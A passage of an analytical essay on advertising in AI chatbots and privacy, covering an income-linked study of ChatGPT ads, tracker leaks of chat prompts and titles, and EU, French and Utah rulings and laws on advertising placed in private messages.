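Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first large study of these advertisements, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, in August 2026. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they created 91 simulated accounts representing different income and racial groups and used 335 prompts to hold more than 127,000 conversations. They recorded 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, or about one advertisement for every 35 conversations. *CHO-Bench* (2026), which built a test of advertisement ranking partly from their data, gives the exact number of conversations as 127,801.

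Accounts associated with lower median household incomes were more likely to get advertisements. The odds of getting one were 2% lower for each additional $1,000 of income, which compounds to about 18% lower for an additional $10,000 (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). The researchers found no significant relationship with race but warned that their sample was too small to rule one out.

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), an October article for the Brookings Institution, examines who sees the advertisements. The study can't explain the difference it found by income. Advertisers may have targeted certain places, or the simulated accounts may have held different kinds of conversations. Simulated accounts also don't show how real people use ChatGPT, though people with less money are presumably less able to pay for a plan without advertisements, which would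 widen the gap.

An unequal distribution of advertisements doesn't break an informational norm by itself. An analyst using contextual integrity can consider it only as a question of fairness, once something else has triggered an evaluation.

The researchers also found that the advertisements were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, which supports part of OpenAI's account. In May, the industry body NAI likewise found labels and controls, though some advertisements lacked a link explaining personalization. Outsiders can see on the screen whether advertisements are separate, but it is harder for them to check that advertising never influences the answers. As Qiu and Mei pointed out about treadmills, nobody outside knows what the system would have written without the advertising money.

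### Conversations that reach trackers

A chatbot can leak personal information without showing advertisements. For the paper *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, researchers at the Madrid institute IMDEA Networks tested nine assistants in Spain in May 2026, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI. They asked the assistants about a medical condition and recorded which outside companies the web pages and Android apps contacted.

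*6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that all nine chatbots contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps also passed on conversation links, automatically generated titles, prompts or screenshots, often with an identifier that could link them to one person. For shared Grok conversations, TikTok received a screenshot. Rejecting cookies left 80.8% of the outside services active.

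A service can contact a tracking company without sending it a conversation, and the researchers counted Google's tracking services as outside companies even when they appeared in Google's own Gemini. They also ran each configuration only once, after pilot runs had given consistent results. The finding about titles and prompts is more serious, because a title such as "Coping with a herpes diagnosis" reveals most of what is sensitive in the conversation.

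A separate study, *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), helps explain how this happens. It intercepted the traffic of general and specialized chatbots and found that trackers received conversation titles, word-for-word prompts and, on many platforms, users' registration email addresses. Many of the leaks seemed unintentional. A tracker routinely collects the title of every web page, and the chatbot had put a summary of the conversation there.

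The Hotmail line inserted a commercial message without moving any information, whereas here information moves without any message appearing. Contextual integrity is enough to condemn this, because a person who asks a chatbot about an illness doesn't expect an advertising company to receive the question, and the company isn't a proper recipient even if the question was passed on through carelessness. Users are unlikely to protest, since nothing on the screen shows that it is happening. Keeping advertisements out of a service doesn't prevent the problem either, since Claude was one of the nine services and its maker keeps advertisements out of it.

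### The case for advertising and the case for refusing it

OpenAI mainly defends advertising as a way to give more people access to ChatGPT. The service is expensive to run, more than a billion people use it each week, and advertisements help cover the cost of serving those who can't or won't pay. When Anthropic mocked advertising in chatbots during the Super Bowl, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Anthropic sold an expensive product to "rich people," while OpenAI believed everyone deserved to use AI, as AIChief reported.

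Many users seem willing to accept advertising in return for free access. Consumer research cited by the marketing firm WARC suggests that about four in five would, according to Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust*. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) reports experiments in which free users preferred a version with advertisements and paying users preferred a subscription. By contrast, most of Xu and colleagues' small sample called advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable, but people can dislike a practice and still choose it over paying $20 a month.

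Under contextual integrity, access is an important consideration in evaluating a breach, because a student who can't afford a subscription gains a great deal from a free assistant. However, access justifies advertising in general better than it justifies reading conversations to choose the advertisements. OpenAI could choose them using only country and time of day, though it would earn less. Access would support reading conversations only if the lost income would force OpenAI to cut the free service.

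According to Qiu and Mei, Anthropic has instead committed that users will see no sponsored links beside conversations with Claude, that advertisers won't influence replies, and that replies won't include product placements users didn't ask for. The first commitment rules out even the labeled, separate advertisements that OpenAI shows.

Soon after OpenAI's announcement, the University of Sydney (2026) published one reason to refuse such advertising. It argued that people consult chatbots in private, for advice and emotional support, so a message placed beside that advice is likely to influence them more than the same message in a public feed. The experiments provide only limited evidence for this. Putting sponsored books first in a chatbot's list barely affected what people chose, though none of them were seeking emotional support.

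Another reason is that advertisements could move from the box into the answer. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* warns of this, and cites an OpenAI executive's suggestion that users might soon ask an advertisement questions directly. OpenAI has since said that it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. That could mean a clearly marked chat with a hotel, which deceives nobody, or something much closer to an embedded advertisement.

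Refusals may not last either. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (November 2024) noted that OpenAI had said it was not interested in putting advertisements in ChatGPT conversations, and advised taking this "with a pinch of salt." Fourteen months later, OpenAI announced its advertising test. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that Anthropic will eventually reverse its position too. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Google had said publicly in January 2026 only that it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app, which is weaker than a refusal.

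### Companion chatbots

Figueroa's argument concerns companion chatbots, but there is still no well-documented case of one taking a sponsor's money and recommending the product as a friend would. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because researchers have checked other kinds of services. Lurie and colleagues tested ChatGPT, the researchers at IMDEA tested general assistants, and Qiu and Mei compared company policies at mainstream services.

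The closest examples are only partial matches. Replika used affection to sell its own subscription. Snapchat's My AI, which appears in the same list as a user's friends, began testing sponsored links in 2023, but people could recognize them as links. According to Privacy International, Microsoft planned an "ad voice" feature for its Copilot assistant that would draw on the whole conversation, not just the latest question. However, Copilot is not sold as a friend.

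So Figueroa's practice remains mostly a prediction. The economic reasons for it are strong, since companions attract long, revealing conversations and many users who don't pay. OpenAI's exclusion of emotionally dependent conversations from advertising suggests that at least one large advertising business sees ads there as a risk to users' trust and to its advertisers.

### Why protests fade

People who stop protesting against a practice may have come to think it acceptable, or they may still think it wrong and have given up. Supporters of a service tend to assume the first. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its advertising test had produced "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users rarely dismissed advertisements. It didn't publish the measurements with that report, and users would also rarely dismiss advertisements that they ignored or didn't notice.

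The two explanations predict different behavior. If the norm has changed, people should call the practice appropriate even when it affects someone else, and show little interest in an alternative that requires no sacrifice. If they are resigned, they should keep disapproving while they use the service, and leave when that becomes easy. Most of Tran and colleagues' respondents doubted that their chats would stay private but still disapproved of sharing them, which fits resignation better.

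A changed norm is more plausible for the News Feed. People had complained about a stream of friends' updates, and within a few years they were writing updates for it. Gmail is less clear. A billion people used it, but it was free and good, and changing email addresses is a nuisance, so we can't infer from their continued use that they approved of the scanning or even knew about it. We can't infer their views from Google's decision to end the scanning either, because nobody had made ending it a condition of staying.

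Even strong protest doesn't prove that a service broke an informational norm. The users who sued over Sponsored Stories objected to working as unpaid endorsers, and critics of ChatGPT's advertisements worry about biased answers at least as much as about privacy. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* urged readers to be as skeptical of OpenAI's assurances as of the advertisements. That objection is about trusting the company, and it would make sense even if ChatGPT chose its advertisements at random.

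OpenAI's free option without advertisements could provide better evidence than complaints or silence about whether users accept having their conversations read to choose advertisements. But users who choose it now get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation, so those who keep the advertisements may just want the tools. The company could offer a random group of free users the full service with advertisements chosen without reading their conversations. If most of them switched, it would be hard to argue that they had accepted having their conversations read.

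## What courts and regulators have decided

In some places, the law limits how a service may advertise in users' conversations. Rulings and penalties show which boundaries between personal and commercial communication courts and regulators enforce, and on what grounds. A rule's scope also helps show its grounds. A rule that forbids even labeled advertisements can't rest on deception alone, and one that forbids advertisements shown to people at random can't rest on the flow of personal information. Rulings and penalties can't show that a norm is morally right, since a legislature may protect a bad custom or neglect a good one.

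### The law against hidden selling

Figueroa bases his legal argument on consumer law. He thinks lawyers rely too much on data protection law, which turns worries about dependence and persuasion into questions about notice, consent and lawful processing. He also expects little from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. In his reading, its bans depend on bad intent and fixed ideas of who is vulnerable, and its transparency rule requires a company to tell users they are talking to a machine, but not that a sponsor is paying for its recommendations.

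His main European authority is Article 7 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which covers misleading omissions. Applied to the face cream, the article requires roughly four things:

1. The companion's recommendation has a commercial purpose.
2. The maker doesn't disclose that purpose.
3. The purpose isn't already apparent from the context.
4. The omission is likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as clicking on a link or buying the cream.

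Clara's case seems to meet the first three conditions, and it doesn't matter that everything the companion says about the cream is true. The fourth is harder to prove because a company could argue that disclosure would have made no difference, citing Salvi and colleagues' experiment, in which labels and a warning had no clear effect on people's choices.

Context matters under Article 7 because it affects what people assume. A shop assistant doesn't have to announce an interest in selling because customers already expect it, but a companion offering sympathy gives no sign of one. If the companion tells Clara that the cosmetics company pays for the recommendation, the second condition is not met and the case fails. The article is therefore about deception, and context helps determine when failing to disclose an interest is deceptive. This supports Figueroa's objection to undisclosed promotions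 but not his wish to keep all advertising out of the dialogue.

Figueroa's American analogies, such as the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, are looser. In his example, someone buys an airline ticket and then sees an offer for travel insurance or a hotel room on what looks like another page of the same checkout. Accepting the offer sends the customer's financial details to a different company and starts a new contract. He reads the Act as protecting people when they think they have finished dealing with the market.

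In this example, however, the customer moves from one seller to another, so both sides of the boundary are commercial. The Act requires the second seller to disclose its terms, explain that it isn't the first seller and get express consent, which are remedies for deception. It also bars the first seller from passing on the customer's card details, which is a rule about who may send what to whom. The Act therefore supports contextual integrity better than it supports a limit on markets.

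The other analogy is Joe Camel, the cartoon character that R.J. Reynolds used to advertise cigarettes. In 1997 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, charged that the campaign was unfair because it led minors to smoke. Figueroa objects instead that it disguised selling as children's entertainment, but the injury the Commission alleged would remain even if every child recognized the cartoon as an advertisement. The Commission dropped the case in 1999 without a final ruling, after the tobacco companies had agreed in a settlement with the states to stop using cartoons. The case suggests that an advertisement may be unlawful, even if people recognize it as one, when it causes serious injury to those who are poorly placed to resist it. That might apply to vodka advertisements shown to depressed users, but much less easily to advertisements for face cream.

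Figueroa says that the companion chatbot laws in California and New York deal with harms such as suicide and dependence but do not address conversational advertising. He proposes an amendment to keep conversational interfaces free of advertising "embedded within dialogue or attributed to the chatbot's persona." Regulators could also act without new legislation. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited the FTC's power to recover money, but the agency can still write rules against unfair or deceptive practices. He thinks European authorities could outlaw microtargeted advertisements in conversations.

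The proposal goes further than any of his precedents because it would forbid sponsored recommendations even when the companion names the sponsor. It would not address one of Clara's main complaints, however, because a labeled box beside the chat would remain legal even if the maker chose its contents by reading what she had confided.

### Advertisements among private emails

A stricter European precedent, which Figueroa doesn't use, concerns the email inbox. The case began as a dispute between two German electricity suppliers, StWL and eprimo. An agency working for eprimo placed advertisements in the inboxes of people who used T-Online's free email service. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Inbox advertising* (2021), both the recipients and the messages were chosen at random. Each message appeared in the list of emails with a subject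 line about cheap electricity and gas. It had a gray background, no sender, and the word "Anzeige" (advertisement) where the date should have been.

StWL sued, and a regional court ordered eprimo to stop, finding the messages misleading and an unacceptable nuisance. A higher court disagreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court how to interpret the law, which it answered on November 25, 2021, in case C-102/20.

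The EU's ePrivacy Directive allows companies to use electronic mail for direct marketing only if the recipient has consented beforehand. The judges reasoned that this rule should protect people from intrusion whatever the technology, so a message displayed in an inbox in the form of an email counts as a use of electronic mail. It was direct marketing because it had a commercial purpose and reached users individually, even though the recipients were chosen at random. StWL did not have to prove that the burden on users was more than a nuisance. The judges did find a burden, because such messages get in the way of real emails as spam does.

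Consent could make the practice lawful. T-Online also sold a version without advertisements, so the judges left the German court to decide whether people who chose the free version had been clearly told how the advertisements would appear and had agreed to this. They added that such messages could be "persistent and unwanted solicitations" under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive if they were frequent enough and users had not consented.

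The eprimo messages carried a label and used no information about the people who saw them. The five parameters gave no grounds for objection, yet the judges described the practice as a possible intrusion into private life. That description is close to Daniel Solove's idea of intrusion, and it covers the act of inserting a message, which contextual integrity missed in Clara's case. Cooley's *Inbox advertising* reports that the judges also contrasted these messages with pop-ups and with banners in the margins or away from the list of private emails. That contrast resembles the one between embedded and adjacent advertisements, although eprimo's messages weren't written in anyone else's voice.

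Deception still played some part in the ruling. The Court of Justice of the European Union warned that users might confuse the messages with real emails and click through to the advertiser's website against their will. A label in the date column evidently didn't remove that risk.

### The French penalties

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has since relied on the judgment against two much larger companies. In November 2024 it fined the telecommunications operator Orange €50 million. CNIL's *Advertisements inserted among emails* explains that Orange, without its customers' consent, had displayed advertisements that looked like emails among their real ones, and that more than 7.8 million people had seen them. Orange was responsible because it sold the spaces and controlled what appeared in them, unlike a provider that merely forwards an advertiser's email. The messages were labeled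 as advertisements, as Botchorichvili notes in *CNIL sanctions Orange with a hefty fine for ads appearing as emails*.

Newman (2024), in *Orange fined EUR50 million for French privacy law breach*, quotes Orange's reply that it had followed common market practice and had not exploited customers' personal data. The second point was no defense under French law, which requires consent to email marketing whether or not the sender has learned anything about the recipient. Orange's point might still persuade someone who thinks of privacy only as the flow of personal information.

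The case against Google followed a 2022 complaint from the campaign group NOYB. In September 2025, the regulator CNIL fined two Google companies a total of €325 million, according to its *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025). Gmail had displayed advertisements between emails in the "Promotions" and "Social" tabs, where 53 million people in France saw them. CNIL also gave Google six months to stop showing such advertisements without consent, after which each company would pay €100,000 for every day of delay. CPO Magazine reports that Google was reviewing the decision and said it had already improved how it presented the advertisements.

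Both fines also cover breaches involving cookies, the small files that websites store on people's devices, so neither total shows how much was imposed for the advertisements alone. In Google's case, the cookie breach affected more than 74 million accounts.

The French penalty concerned the advertisements that stayed in Gmail after Google stopped scanning mail to choose them. Gmail's "Promotions" tab sorts emails that others have sent to the user, such as a newsletter from a shop. An advertisement that Google has sold is not one of those emails, even if it looks much the same, which weakens any argument Google might have made that people expect advertising in a tab with that name.

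The CNIL also considered design in both decisions. It noted in Orange's favor that the company had switched in November 2023 to a display that clearly distinguished advertisements from emails. Google changed the look of its advertisements in April 2023, but the CNIL found that users still couldn't clearly tell them from emails. The regulator seems to object to advertisements that both appear in a private space and look like emails, because a redesign wouldn't help if placement alone decided the matter, and labeling its advertisements didn't spare Orange this part of the fine.

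The inbox rule may or may not extend to companion chatbots. Lexgo's *Prohibition of online advertising in a list of e-mails or messages* quotes the legal definition of electronic mail, which begins with "any text, voice, sound or image message sent over a public communications network." A companion's messages might fit that wording. But the judgment protected a space for messages from other people, and in a companion app every message comes from the service itself. However, a sponsored remark in a friend's voice is surely harder to recognize as an ad than a gray line in an inbox.

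A later EU judgment bears on companies that promote their own products, as Replika did with its selfie. Chambers' *Relaxation of the rules on direct marketing* describes how the publisher Inteligo Media sent a newsletter that encouraged readers to use up their free articles sooner, so that they would consider paying. The court classed the newsletter as direct marketing because its underlying aim was commercial. By that reasoning, "I miss you" could be marketing too if a company sends it to sell subscriptions. But the court also gave a broad reading to an exception that lets companies market to existing customers without prior consent. The exception covers only a company's own similar products, so it would not apply to a cosmetics firm that paid for a place in someone else's chatbot.

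### Utah's rule for mental health chatbots

In 2025 Utah passed House Bill 452, which deals directly with advertising in chatbot conversations. It covers chatbots that hold conversations like those a person would have with a therapist, if the supplier presents the product as able to help with mental health or a reasonable person would believe that it can. A company therefore can't avoid the law just by calling its product entertainment. Some companion chatbots would probably be covered, but one that offers only friendship might not be.

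As enacted, the law allows the chatbot to advertise a product in a conversation only if it clearly identifies the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship or business tie. The supplier may not use what the user writes to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, but it may use the conversation to decide when to advertise the chatbot itself. The law doesn't stop a chatbot from recommending a licensed therapist. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500.

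The ban on using what people write is very close to contextual integrity. Users confide in the chatbot for support, and the supplier may not use what they write for another purpose, even if no outsider sees it and the advertisement is labeled. The rule on the advertisement itself addresses deception, and disclosure satisfies it. Utah's lawmakers didn't adopt the view that a sales pitch has no place in a therapeutic conversation, so a chatbot could lawfully recommend the same sponsored face cream to every user as long as it named the sponsor.

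### Respect for context

The United States came close to making "respect for context" a general privacy rule. It was the third of seven principles in the White House's 2012 privacy bill of rights, which Congress never enacted. Google and privacy campaigners both welcomed the document, and Nissenbaum suspected this was because they understood "context" differently.

Her paper traces one reading of context, as a firm's business model, to comments that companies sent to the government. TRUSTe, which certifies privacy practices, wanted limits on data use to reflect the needs of each company's business model. AT&T wanted to describe uses in broad categories such as "for marketing purposes."

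Nissenbaum objects that this lets a firm set its own standard. She also argues that treating the technology as the context would permit whatever a system makes possible. For example, when users became able to delete tracking cookies, companies found other ways to follow them from site to site, and nobody could object under this reading. Treating the industry as the context is somewhat better, since its standards bind more than one firm, but companies that depend on information for their business would write the rules for its use. Nissenbaum's solution was to add the word "social" before "context."

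She tests the readings on an American law that generally forbids telephone companies to intercept, disclose or use the content of calls, except for purposes such as providing the service or protecting their property. Under the business model reading, a company could scan conversations for signs of what its customers might buy. If the context is instead the social activity of talking to people, the company is only a go-between. It may check the line but do no more, because people would otherwise speak less freely about love, politics or business.

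The telephone law is also the best precedent for Anupam Datta's "use" parameter. A telephone company can already hear every call, so limiting who receives the information would achieve little. The law instead restricts what the company may do with it. A messaging service is in much the same position. The position of a companion chatbot's maker is somewhat different, because its software takes part in the conversation and has to process what Clara writes in order to answer.

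### The case against a contextual standard in court

Diamantis doubts that such a standard would survive litigation, even with the social reading of context. He uses legal realism, which studies what judges are likely to decide instead of what they should decide. He assumes a neutral judge who sincerely tries to apply contextual integrity in a dispute between a person and a company that collects data.

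The judge first has to identify the context. Nissenbaum compares people who search on Google to readers in a library. Diamantis expects Google to describe them as consumers of its service, or even as the product it offers to advertisers, and the websites and advertisers on the results page may describe them in other ways. The judge has no basis in the theory for preferring the user's description. Clara would face the same difficulty if she called the companion her friend and its maker called it an entertainment app.

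Even comparing a search engine to a library, which favors the user, can backfire on defenders of privacy. Diamantis had to show a driver's license to get his son a library card, so Google could argue that it may also demand identification before anyone searches.

The judge then has to weigh the purposes of the context and values such as autonomy, democracy, efficiency, security and the pursuit of wealth, and the theory doesn't rank them. Diamantis suggests that contextual integrity may therefore have no clear-cut violations. But a practice the company never disclosed is plainly wrong under a theory based on consent.

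He argues that this uncertainty helps whoever can afford better lawyers. Companies can hire the few experts who understand the technology, and they can present the same position in every court. They also design the product and write the privacy policy, which an uncertain judge may treat as evidence of what both sides expected. A user who wins does little to help other users, because a ruling about one context offers little guidance on another.

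This objection is strong against asking judges to apply the theory directly, but weaker against lawmakers who use it to write rules. American health privacy law is definite enough that Barth and colleagues could express much of it in logic, and a judge who applies it doesn't have to decide what medicine is for. Utah's ban on using what people write to choose advertisements is similar. Diamantis suggests adding flat prohibitions to the theory, such as one on facial recognition in public places, but wonders whether the result would still be contextual integrity. It perhaps wouldn't be as a test for every dispute, but it still could be as a set of reasons for choosing which practices to prohibit.

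### Simple rules and their limits

The simpler rules would have different effects for Clara. The table shows the effect of each rule on its own, assuming that the rule applies to her companion.

| Rule | The maker reads her messages to choose an advertisement | The companion recommends the cream and names the sponsor | The companion recommends it and hides the payment | A labeled box beside the chat shows everyone the same advertisement |
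| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 7 on misleading omissions | Not covered | Allowed | Forbidden if it is likely to affect her decision | Allowed |
| The inbox judgment | Not covered | Needs her consent | Needs her consent | Probably allowed |
| Utah's law | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Figueroa's proposed ban | Not covered | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

The inbox cases are evidence of how a fairly simple rule works in practice. The rule still needed interpretation, since two German courts disagreed about the same advertisements. But once the EU court had settled the point, the French regulator could apply the rule to other companies without asking what email is for. Google tried the sort of small redesign that Diamantis expects companies to use against a contextual standard, but it failed.

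Well-funded companies can challenge simple rules too. While contesting its fine, Orange challenged the constitutionality of the French law that let three authorities punish the same unsolicited marketing. Hogan Lovells' *The constitutional censure of the cumulative enforcement regime of Article L. 34-5* reports that the Constitutional Council agreed in June 2026 and struck down those enforcement powers with effect from October 31, 2027. The ban on marketing without consent remains, and Orange can't use the ruling against its own fine. But unless the legislature replaces the enforcement provisions by that date, no authority will be able to fine companies under that article. Until then, the first authority to act excludes the others. The size of a fine can depend heavily on which one acts first, because the consumer protection authority can fine a company at most €375,000, while the CNIL fined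 Orange €50 million.

A ban on advertising in companion dialogue would also have unclear cases, such as a companion that suggests its maker's premium plan, or one that recommends exercise more often because a treadmill company pays for the change. If the ban covered only named products, sponsors would have a reason to buy the less visible kinds of influence that Qiu and Mei describe. A ban on accepting money to influence replies would be harder to evade but would prohibit some harmless practices, such as a labeled paid recommendation in answer to a direct question about skin care.

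Mandatory separation is a milder rule that would let a free service earn money from advertisements, and anyone could check compliance by looking at the screen. OpenAI already separates advertisements from ChatGPT's answers, so the rule would require little change and would not stop the company from reading conversations to choose which advertisements to show. Preventing that would take a second rule like Utah's, which is much harder to check from outside.
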